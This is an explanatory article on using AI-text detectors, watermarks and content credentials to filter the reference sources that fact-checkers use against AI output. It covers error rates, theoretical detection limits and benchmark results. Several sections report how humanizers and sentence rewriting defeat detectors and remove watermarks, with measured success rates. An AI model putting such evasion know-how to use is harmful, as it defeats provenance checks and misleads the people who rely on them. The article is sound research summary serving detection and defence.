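# AI-text detectors, watermarks and content credentials as filters for reference sources

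## What a filter for reference sources has to do

AI-text detectors, watermarks and content credentials are tools for finding out where a text came from, including whether a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) wrote it. Most people know detectors from disputes about student essays, but publishers use them too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) lists the newsletter platform Substack, the news-rating service NewsGuard and a firm that scans manuscripts among the partners of Pangram, a detector company. A related use is to filter reference sources, which are the encyclopedia articles, research papers, news stories and web pages that people and programs use to check an AI system's output.

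Automated fact-checkers retrieve documents that bear on a claim, then compare the claim with them. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that most research on such systems assumes the documents are sound, although any corruption in them carries through to the verdict.

Suppose a checker compares an AI system's answer with three web pages, and all three agree with it. The agreement is a good reason to trust the answer if three people wrote the pages from separate evidence. But if a language model wrote them, perhaps the same one that gave the answer, the pages and the answer may all contain the same mistake.

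AI search engines sometimes cite AI-generated pages. In *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search-marketing specialist Lily Ray describes asking one of them, Perplexity, for news about her industry. It reported a September 2025 Google ranking update that never happened, citing two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray caught the error because she knew the field, but the citations would have satisfied most readers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through Pangram's AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% of them.

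### What each instrument tests

A detector uses only the wording of a text. It gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags it as AI if the score reaches a chosen threshold. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested several detectors, Pangram is a neural network trained to distinguish AI writing from human writing, while GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text. A detector needs no help from the author or the company that runs the language model, so a checker can use it on any web page. But it relies on resemblance, so it can wrongly flag the work of people who write like language models.

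A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator puts into its word choices and that a matching program can detect. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which software picks a random set of "green" tokens (words or pieces of words) before each word and makes the model more likely to use them. A statistical test then checks whether green tokens appear more often than chance would explain. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a different method, described in its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A secret key and the few preceding words determine which of several suitable words comes next, and anyone with the key can check whether a text fits those choices. A match means that Claude was probably involved in writing the text. Without a match, the writer could be a person or another company's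 model. The method also has fewer word choices to use in factual prose, which makes up most of the text in reference sources. For example, only one word is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

A content credential is a signed record, attached to a file or text, that identifies the issuer and gives their account of how the content was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes the open standard for these records. The issuer's software lists statements about the file, such as when it was created, with what tools, and whether AI was used. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statements and hash with a private key. A reader's software can check whether anyone has changed the file or the record since the signing, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted issuers, but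 it can't check whether the statements are true. A publisher could sign a false account of how an article was produced, and the signature would still be valid. Because credentials are optional, C2PA also warns against assuming that a file without one is less trustworthy.

### Two kinds of error

Any filter that sorts texts into human and AI can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-generated texts that it fails to flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write this for a detector with score s and threshold τ:

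FPR = Pr[s ≥ τ | human-written]

FNR = Pr[s < τ | AI-generated]

Raising the threshold τ lowers the false positive rate (FPR) because fewer human texts score that high, but it raises the false negative rate (FNR) or leaves it unchanged.

In a classroom, a false positive is the worse error because a teacher who acts on one punishes a student for honest work. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that schools cap the false positive rate at a low level and accept missing more AI-written text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that a detector score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

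A filter for references has different priorities from a detector used on student work. A false positive removes one good source, which can usually be replaced on a well-covered question but may have been the only one on an obscure question. A false negative lets an AI-written page into the references, where the checker will count its agreement as confirmation. This error goes unnoticed because, while a wrongly accused student can protest, no one is in a position to complain about a page that should have been kept out.

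Misses are also much harder to count than false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked the false positive rates of GPTZero and Pangram on applications submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since nearly every flag on those must be a false positive. The researchers had no comparable set for measuring the false negative rate, because they did not know which of the later applicants had used AI. An organisation that filters references has the same problem. It can use old texts to measure how many good sources it rejects, but to measure how many bad ones it admits, it needs texts known to be AI-written that resemble the ones it will meet.

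A percentage of flagged texts is often a flag rate, the share of texts flagged when their true origin is unknown, rather than an error rate. Karr and colleagues ran two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, which gives a false positive rate of zero on that sample. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. These are flag rates, because some of the later authors may well have used AI. The 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos report for cited web pages is also a flag rate.

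Jabarian and Imas recommend lowering the threshold when misses are worse than false alarms, but this may not help much. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the recent abstracts or draft new ones, then tried several thresholds on the results. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut Pangram's false negative rate from 13.8% to 10.5% and GPTZero's only from 38.6% to 37.6%. Most of the missed texts scored well below both thresholds.

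### How much AI text gets through

What a checker needs to know is the make-up of the sources that survive the filter. Call the true share of AI-generated text in the original collection its prevalence, p. Of the AI texts, a fraction FNR gets through, which comes to p·FNR of the whole collection. Of the human texts, a fraction 1 − FPR gets through, or (1 − p)(1 − FPR) of the whole. Residual contamination, the share of AI-generated text among the sources that the filter lets through, is therefore

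residual contamination = p·FNR / (p·FNR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR))

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. With this value for p, 10,000 crawlable pages would include 2,400 with AI text and 7,600 without. The FNR is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on how the AI text was produced.

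*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an FNR of 0.3396% and an FPR of 0.0041% for their company's newest detector. Epoch AI made the task harder by showing language models five passages by a particular writer and asking for a new piece in the same style. Three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the resulting texts. Karr and colleagues used a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human, and both detectors then missed at least 96%. The following results for the 10,000 pages ignore the FPR because it is so close to zero.

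| AI text in the collection | FNR | AI pages admitted | Human pages admitted | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like that in the Pangram 4 tests | 0.34% | 8 | 7,600 | 0.1% |
| Written to imitate a particular author | 10% | 240 | 7,600 | 3.1% |
| Passed through a humanizer | 96% | 2,304 | 7,600 | 23.3% |

The same filter can leave a collection almost clean or almost untouched. The result in the bottom row is arguably worse than having no filter, because the checker now has a reason to trust pages that are nearly as contaminated as before. The table gives a range of outcomes rather than a forecast, because real collections will mix all these kinds of AI text in unknown proportions. The calculation also assumes that pages AI only edited are as easy to catch as pages it wrote outright.

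It helps to rewrite the formula in odds, that is, AI pages per human page:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × FNR / (1 − FPR)

When the FPR is small, the multiplier is almost equal to the FNR, so a filter needs an FNR of about 3% to bring a collection from 24% AI text down to 1%. The detectors in Epoch AI's imitation test all had FNRs well above that.

The formula applies to any filter, not just detectors. If a filter discards only texts with a readable watermark, and half the AI text in the collection comes from models that don't add one, its FNR is at least 50%, however good the reader program is, and residual contamination is at least 13.6%. A filter that admits only pages with a content credential can instead have a high FPR, because it rejects human-written pages that lack one, and this raises the AI share of what is left. If 90% of human-written pages lack a credential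 and 2% of AI pages have one, the filter admits 760 human pages and 48 AI pages, so nearly 6% of what is left is AI text. With a negligible FPR, the same 48 pages would make up 0.6%.

Where AI text is rare, false positives become the main problem. If 1% of 10,000 sources are AI-generated, a detector that catches every one of them but has an FPR of 4% will flag those 100 along with 396 of the 9,900 human texts, so about four flags in five will be wrong. At a prevalence of 24%, only about one flag in nine would be wrong. The 4% comes from Epoch AI's test, in which the detector Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495 human passages written before ChatGPT. However, 16 of the 19 were fiction. On blogs and scientific writing, which are closer to what a checker would consult, it flagged 3 of 330. With that FPR and 1% prevalence, a little under half the flags would be wrong. Three passages are a small sample,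 but they suggest that an FPR averaged over every kind of writing may mislead someone who filters only one kind.

### Origin, accuracy and independence

All these rates measure how well a filter establishes origin, meaning whether a person or a model wrote the text. A checker also needs the reference to be accurate and independent of the system under test, so that its content derives neither from that system nor from a source that both relied on. A reference can easily meet one of these three requirements without meeting the others, though people tend to treat them as one.

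Human writing can be false, and even a perfect AI-text detector would let it through. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* (2026) recounts how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Smithsonian Magazine reports a more worrying case, in which the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania and chatbots later presented it as real. Examining the prose more closely does not solve this problem. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that experience with automated fact-checking has shown that the surface form of a claim is not enough to predict whether it is true.

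AI writing can be accurate. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 search questions with known answers, collected ten web pages for each, and had a language model combine those pages into 20 new articles per question. The new articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages did, 67% of the time against 52%. As the researchers added the articles to the pool, AI-written pages came to fill about 80% of the top ten search results, but the share of questions that an AI system answered correctly from those results stayed between 68% and 71%. Monitoring only the accuracy of the answers would therefore not have revealed the shift to AI-written sources. Models from a single family wrote the articles, produced the answers and graded them, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

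The amount of separate evidence behind each answer did change. The 20 new articles drew on the same ten pages, so they added no new observations, and an error in those pages could now appear many times. Kumari gives an everyday example in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*. One website tests a gadget, an AI system summarises the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide and a third rewrites the guide. A later AI system finds several pages that agree, but all of them are based on one test. If the test was wrong, the answer and the pages used to check it have a correlated error, meaning they contain the same mistake because they share a source.

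A text's origin is at best a rough guide to its independence. If a reporter takes a figure from a chatbot but writes the article unaided, no detector or watermark reader should flag it, and the publisher can truthfully sign it as a person's work. Conversely, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text can carry Claude's mark when Claude only translated or summarised what someone else had written. A filter that rejects all marked text would discard a marked machine translation of a scientist's own field measurements but keep the reporter's article.

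## Mathematical results on how far detection can go

Better design can fix some of a detector's weaknesses, but other limits apply to any possible detector. Researchers have derived several of these limits mathematically and have also proved what watermarks can and cannot do.

### How overlap limits every detector

Some texts do not contain enough information to reveal their origin. Both a person and a language model could write "Paris is the capital of France", and no detector could tell from the sentence which of them did. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that perfect detection would require that there be no text both sources could produce.

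Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much the probability distributions of AI and human texts differ. For any set of possible texts, such as all those containing the word "delve", there may be a gap between the chance that an AI text belongs to the set and the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest such gap across all sets. It is 0 if people and AI produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

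A detector in effect picks one such set, namely the texts it flags. The share of AI texts it flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. In terms of the two error rates,

FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − TV

If the total variation distance between human and AI writing is 0.1, a detector's false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least 90%, so a detector that never flags human writing will miss at least 90% of AI writing.

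Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, a common measure of a detector's performance. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of AI texts caught against the FPR at every possible threshold. Since the share caught can never exceed the FPR by more than TV, the curve has a ceiling, and the area under that ceiling gives the bound:

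AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, this comes to 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. No detector could then rank an AI text above a human one more than 59.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FNR if the FPR is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 9% |

As the bottom row shows, a detector could reach an AUROC of 0.995, which looks almost perfect, and still let through 9% of AI texts. To bring a collection from 24% AI text down to 1% while rejecting only 1% of human pages, a filter needs an FNR of about 3%, which requires a TV of at least 0.96. If the filter could reject half of the human pages, which may be acceptable on a well-covered question, the minimum TV would drop to about 0.48.

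The bound holds for any value of TV and does not determine it. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve, and *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection will work only until models imitate human writing closely enough, which they are trained to do. The argument uses Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much worse a model predicts human text than a perfect predictor would. Training a model to predict text lowers KL, and if KL reaches zero, so does TV.

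However, KL adds up over the tokens of a text. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less on a 500-token passage, the total KL must be at most 0.02, or 0.00004 per token. An excellent predictor could still have a much higher KL than that. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, companies also train it to give helpful answers, which can make its prose less like ordinary human writing.

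Rewriting might also close the gap. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves an upper limit on the total variation distance between human text and AI text that has been rewritten repeatedly. The limit falls with more rounds of rewriting and with a larger sample of human text to imitate. But the sample has to be large compared with the variety of texts in question, which is very hard to achieve for whole articles.

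### Why longer texts are easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound looks so discouraging because it treats a detector as seeing a single sample. Small differences accumulate, so two sources that are hard to tell apart by one sentence may be easy to tell apart by a hundred. The researchers showed that if TV is anything above 0, the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples a detector needs grows roughly as

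(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

Halving the TV therefore quadruples the amount of text needed for the same AUROC.

Suppose, for example, that a stylistic feature appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and that AI and human text are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.1 per sentence. A detector flags a text if more than half of its sentences have the feature, and tosses a coin if exactly half do. Its FPR and FNR are equal, and the table gives their value for references of different lengths. The last column repeats the calculation for a feature that appears in 50.5% of AI sentences and 49.5% of human ones.

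| Length of text | Each error rate, TV 0.1 per sentence | Each error rate, TV 0.01 per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 45% | 49.5% |
| 10 sentences (a short encyclopedia entry) | 38% | 49% |
| 100 sentences (a long article) | 16% | 46% |
| 400 sentences | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 sentences (a book) | practically 0 | 24% |

With a TV of 0.1 per sentence, the detector does little better than guessing on the encyclopedia entry but has more than enough evidence to classify the book. With a TV of 0.01, it misclassifies even the book about one time in four. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives that a detector needs about four times as much text if half of the AI text is human-like.

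All these calculations treat the pieces of text as independent samples, but the sentences of a book share an author, a subject and often an editor, so they are not independent. Suppose one human author uses the feature in 55% of her sentences. A detector that reads all 5,000 will become almost certain that an AI wrote the book. Extra length reduces errors due to chance but worsens errors due to an author's habits. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) therefore treats human writing as many distributions, whereas the original bound compares AI writing with a single known distribution of human writing.

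Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version of their result for dependent samples. Detection then requires more text, and the extra amount grows as the dependence gets stronger and the groups of related sentences get larger. If the dependence runs through a whole book, each added page brings some evidence but also raises the amount required. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that the overlap formula alone does not guarantee that errors disappear as texts get longer.

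Pooling several documents gives a detector more text. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account, where a detector can examine many posts together to decide whether the account is run by a bot. Someone checking references could similarly pool the pages of a website, but the result would be reliable only if all the pages had the same origin. Pooling would give a single verdict for a site that publishes both human and AI articles.

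### Whether a watermark can survive every rewrite

A model's operator adds a watermark deliberately, so detecting it does not depend on natural differences between human and AI writing. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high, in which case their bound allows nearly perfect detection. This does not settle whether detection still works after someone changes the text.

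Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or light editing. A strong watermark would survive anything that someone with limited computing power could do to the text without making it significantly worse. The researchers proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the operator keeps the key secret:

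- The person removing the mark can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the original prompt.
- That person can also make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead to any of the good responses.

The proof relies on the watermark having a low false positive rate, which requires the scheme to leave most of the good responses to a prompt unmarked. Someone who can move freely from one good response to another, without knowing which are marked, will therefore probably end up at an unmarked one.

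The theorem requires watermark removal to preserve a text's quality, but not its meaning. For example, replacing an essay with a different one that would earn the same grade counts as a successful removal. That is enough for someone filling a website with passable articles. But someone who needs to keep particular facts and arguments has fewer versions to choose from, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of them is unmarked.

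Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is usually no harder than writing it, so a model that can write a good response can probably recognise one. They defend the second by arguing that a watermark needs many acceptable responses to choose among, so a prompt with only one right answer leaves no room to vary the text or to watermark it. They also removed the watermarks of three existing schemes, including that of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and GPT-4 rated the resulting texts only slightly worse on average.

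Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found problems with each. To test the assumption about varying text, they made long series of changes, up to 1,000 for single-word edits, and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. If the changes could lead to any good response regardless of the starting text, the models could only have guessed. Instead, the models identified the right starting text in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed a second or third model.

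This counts against the proof's method more than its conclusion, since a story about a lighthouse keeper may still be recognisable after every trace of its watermark has gone. Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small changes can connect all the good responses. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably produce very muddled stories along the way, which someone insisting on quality at every step would have to reject.

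To test the assumption about judging quality, the researchers compared automated judges with human ratings of 795 changed texts. The best judge's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 77%, and its mistakes add up over hundreds of changes. Across three watermarking schemes and seven kinds of change, attempts to remove the watermark succeeded 26% of the time on average. People who reviewed a sample of the successes judged about 60% of them worse than the originals, which reduced the estimated success rate to about 10%.

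However, someone trying to remove a watermark will choose a method that works, so the success rate of the most effective method is a better guide to security than the average. Rewriting sentences removed one scheme's watermark 75% of the time, or an estimated 49% after the quality review. That review covered at most 20 texts for each combination of scheme and method. Most of the automated judges were models from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues predicted that better models would make both of their assumptions easier to satisfy. These results suggest that removal was harder in 2025 than the theorem implies, but not hard enough for an operator to promise that a watermark will last.

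The theorem also matters less when nobody is trying to remove the mark. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks can still help keep AI text out of training data, and the same should apply to reference collections. If a publisher pastes a chatbot's answer into a web page and changes a few words, a weak watermark may be enough for a filter to detect the text.

### Watermarks that nobody can notice

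A watermark could also fail by damaging the text or by wrongly marking human work. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, proved that it is possible to avoid both problems. Using a standard assumption from cryptography, they constructed a scheme with three properties:

- **Undetectability.** Without the secret key, no feasible computation can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even for someone who can send it any prompts they like. This means that the quality cannot noticeably suffer, since a drop in quality would be a way to detect the mark.
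- **Soundness.** Any text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector.
- **Completeness.** The detector finds the mark in almost every response that involved enough random choice.

A watermark's soundness protects human authors better than any ordinary detector can. It holds whatever a person's style, because the watermark's pattern depends on a random key and not on how people usually write. Even a person who writes exactly like a chatbot is still protected, as long as they did not copy from one.

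This result is compatible with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because a mark can be impossible to notice and still be removable. Christ and colleagues proved that someone with enough access to the model can get unmarked text out of any undetectable scheme. They considered this impractical at the time, estimating that an 8,000-token response from GPT-4 would cost about $960 to produce this way, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary response.

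Completeness depends on entropy, which measures how much random choice went into a text. Christ and colleagues define the empirical entropy of a response as −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce it. A response with a probability of one half has 1 bit of entropy, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. If a model always answers a question in the same words, the answer has zero entropy, and any watermark would have to change it, which people could notice.

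The same problem affects responses with only a little entropy. If a response has at most t bits, there are at most 2ᵗ responses as likely as that one. Someone could ask the same question repeatedly, count how often each response appears and compare the counts with the original model's. This would easily reveal a watermark at 10 bits, where there are only about 1,000 responses to track, but would be infeasible at 100 bits. Undetectable schemes therefore have to leave low-entropy text unmarked.

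In the main scheme, the entropy needed to read the watermark grows with the square root of the text's length. If every word contributes the same amount, a long enough text will contain enough entropy, but halving the entropy per word quadruples the length required. This is a problem for reference works, because factual prose has little entropy per word and may need to be much longer than fiction before a watermark is readable. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) has a similar restriction. It guarantees that a mark will resist tampering only if the text has a long enough stretch with a sufficient share of high-entropy tokens.

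### Error limits for stated conditions

No watermark can be both useful and certain to survive, so an operator might instead state how often its detector makes mistakes under particular conditions. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) propose a way to do this for companies that must mark AI text under the EU's AI Act.

An operator first collects texts that it knows carry its watermark and others that it knows do not. They should match the texts it expects to test in language, length, model version and amount of editing. When a new text arrives, the detector compares its score with those of each group and calculates

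p = (1 + number of texts in the group with a score at least as extreme) / (1 + number of texts in the group)

For the unmarked group, "extreme" means high, and for the marked group it means low. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% risk of attributing its watermark to an unmarked text and a 10% risk of ruling it out in a marked one. It then rules out "unmarked" if p for that group is 1% or less, and "marked" if p for that group is 10% or less. The result is "watermark supported" if only "marked" remains, "not supported" if only "unmarked" remains, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unmarked examples, because with fewer, p cannot get that low.

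The error limits hold on average over possible sets of examples, without any theory of how human and AI writing differ. They do require exchangeability, meaning that the new text could just as well have been one of the examples. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found error rates very close to the chosen limits when this condition held. When they replaced 15% of the tokens in watermarked texts but compared them with unedited examples, the detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of cases, compared with the intended 10%.

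This is a serious problem for anyone checking web pages, because they rarely know how much a page has been edited. Small edits also do disproportionate damage in the simulated scheme, because the mark on each token depends on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of these groups of five remain intact. The detector cannot distinguish the intact groups from the others, so it needs nearly three times as much text to compensate.

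Text length mattered just as much. With 10% of tokens replaced, the detector's result supported the presence of a watermark in 90% of marked texts of 3,200 tokens, but only 24% of those of 200 tokens. About two-thirds of the short texts came back "inconclusive". A filter that discarded only texts with a supported watermark would let 76% of the short marked texts through. If it also discarded the inconclusive ones, it would catch about 90%, but it would also discard many unmarked pages. The simulation used artificial text and one simple watermark, so these figures illustrate the method and do not predict how any company's watermark will perform.

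Even a correct "not supported" result, like any missing watermark, does not show that a person wrote the text, because the same model could have produced it with the watermark switched off.

### How far apart human and AI writing are

None of these theorems gives the TV between human and AI writing today, and nobody can calculate it directly. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ passages of 300 tokens, and a direct calculation would need the probability of each one under both sources. Sadasivan and colleagues instead estimated the TV by sorting tokens into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups in web text and in the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The estimated TV fell as model size increased. But grouping tokens hides many of the differences between them, and a trend among four old models is weak evidence about current chatbots.

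TV also has no single value, because it depends on which people and which model are compared, what they are writing and how long the text is. A model imitating a particular author will have a different TV from one writing in its usual style.

Tests of detectors can at least give a minimum. Rearranging the inequality for the two error rates gives

TV ≥ 1 − FPR − FNR

The error rates that Glickenhaus and colleagues report for Pangram 4 imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.996 for texts like those in their tests, apart from sampling error. When Karr and colleagues used a humanizer, the two detectors they tested each missed at least 96% of the AI texts, which implies a lower bound on TV of at most 0.04. The true TV for those texts could be that low or close to 1, since a better detector might pick up differences that both detectors missed.

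## Tests of detectors on text of known origin

The total variation distance between human and AI writing limits every detector's accuracy, but how close a detector gets to that limit depends on its design and the texts it receives. Researchers measure this by running detectors on texts of known origin.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. They rely on the tendency of chatbots to choose likely words, while people more often choose unlikely ones. Such a detector works in four steps:

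1. A language model goes through the text and, before each token, gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The detector takes the probability p of the token that actually comes next and computes its surprise in bits, −log₂ p, which is higher for less likely tokens.
3. It averages the surprise over the whole text.
4. It flags the text if the average is below a threshold.

A simple average can mislead, because texts on some subjects contain surprising words no matter who writes them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested two open-source detectors that use more refined methods. Binoculars uses a second language model to estimate how much surprise to expect, then compares the actual surprise with this estimate. An average of 4 bits per token would suggest a human author if the expected figure were 3.5, and an AI if it were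 5. Fast-DetectGPT generates many variations of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than they are.

The other main design is a classifier, a neural network that learns to separate human from AI writing using labelled examples. Pangram's detector is one. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, and Pangram itself describe how developers train such a detector:

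1. They collect human-written texts, usually from before 2022, and have language models write a counterpart to each. Since both texts in a pair cover the same subject, the network can't succeed just by learning which subjects chatbots write about.
2. The network predicts the origin of each text, and the training software adjusts it to reduce its mistakes.
3. The developers run the network on large collections of human writing and look for texts that it wrongly flags.
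4. They add those texts to the training set, train the network again and repeat the search several times.

Pangram says it added the last two steps because its first training set had too few difficult examples to raise the detector's accuracy from 99% to 99.999%.

Predictability detectors need no labelled examples, but good classifiers are now much more accurate. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, compared several detectors on AI-written reviews of research papers, with thresholds that allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two predictability detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, caught 54% and 46% of the reviews, while the open-source classifier EditLens caught 96%.

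### A comparison on matched texts

Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human-written texts from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart to each. The researchers tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier that OpenAI trained on the output of GPT-2.

Jabarian and Imas explain that the companies do not disclose their thresholds to users and that a score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors. They therefore calculated a threshold for each detector and genre, choosing the one that gave the largest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the FPR. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the FPR and the second is the false negative rate (FNR) for the language model whose texts the detector missed most often.

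| Genre | Human texts | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
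| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |

All three commercial detectors did well, and they generally made fewer errors on longer texts. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts, depending on genre.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same texts on which they measured the errors. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels. Someone filtering web pages would not know in advance which ones were AI-written, and would probably use a single threshold for everything.

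Jabarian and Imas also tested fixed thresholds, then thresholds that kept the FPR below a chosen cap. The ranges below cover the four language models.

| Detector | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | FNR at a threshold of 0.5 | FNR with FPR capped at 0.5% | FNR with FPR capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0–0.1% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0–0.8% |
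| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 99–100% | 97–98% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. When the threshold was lowered to allow a false positive rate of up to 5%, which is often acceptable in a filter for references, it missed less than 1%. The texts it had missed at 0.5 still scored higher than nearly all the human ones. Lowering the threshold helped much less in the tests by Karr and colleagues, where most of the missed texts had very low scores.

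Adjusting GPTZero's threshold gives users almost no choice between fewer false positives and more detected AI texts. Its false positive rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all its scores on human texts must lie close to 0 or 1. The human texts it wrongly flagged scored as high as the AI texts, so a threshold strict enough to clear them would detect no AI texts.

The choice of texts makes the results less useful for checking references. Half of the human texts are excerpts from novels published before 2000, and none are encyclopedia articles or research papers. The results for the 300 news articles and 200 blog posts are the most relevant.

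The researchers ran a separate test on about 160 human texts of fewer than 50 words and their AI counterparts. They left out Originality.ai because it rejected some of the texts. Pangram's FPR reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews. It missed 2 of the 9 news texts by Claude Opus 4 (22%), while GPTZero missed 4 (44%). Parts of the test may have been too easy. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a counterpart to a crude joke from a blog, it declined, and they used its refusal as the AI text.

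Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI text through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Pangram then missed at most 5% of the texts in any genre, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, depending on the genre. But Pangram missed nearly everything that passed through the humanizer Karr and colleagues used.

The humanized texts could also be inaccurate. One example began as a real news story about a North Dakota bill that failed in a state Senate vote. Claude Sonnet 4's version quoted a sponsor who does not appear in the original, and StealthGPT's rewrite of that version attributed the bill's failure to a "recent court loss". Both would be bad references, and the rewrite would be less accurate and harder for most detectors to catch.

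### The company's test of Pangram 4

Pangram released Pangram 4 in July 2026. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that it has a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate of 0.3396%. The Decoder notes in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) that Pangram ran the tests itself.

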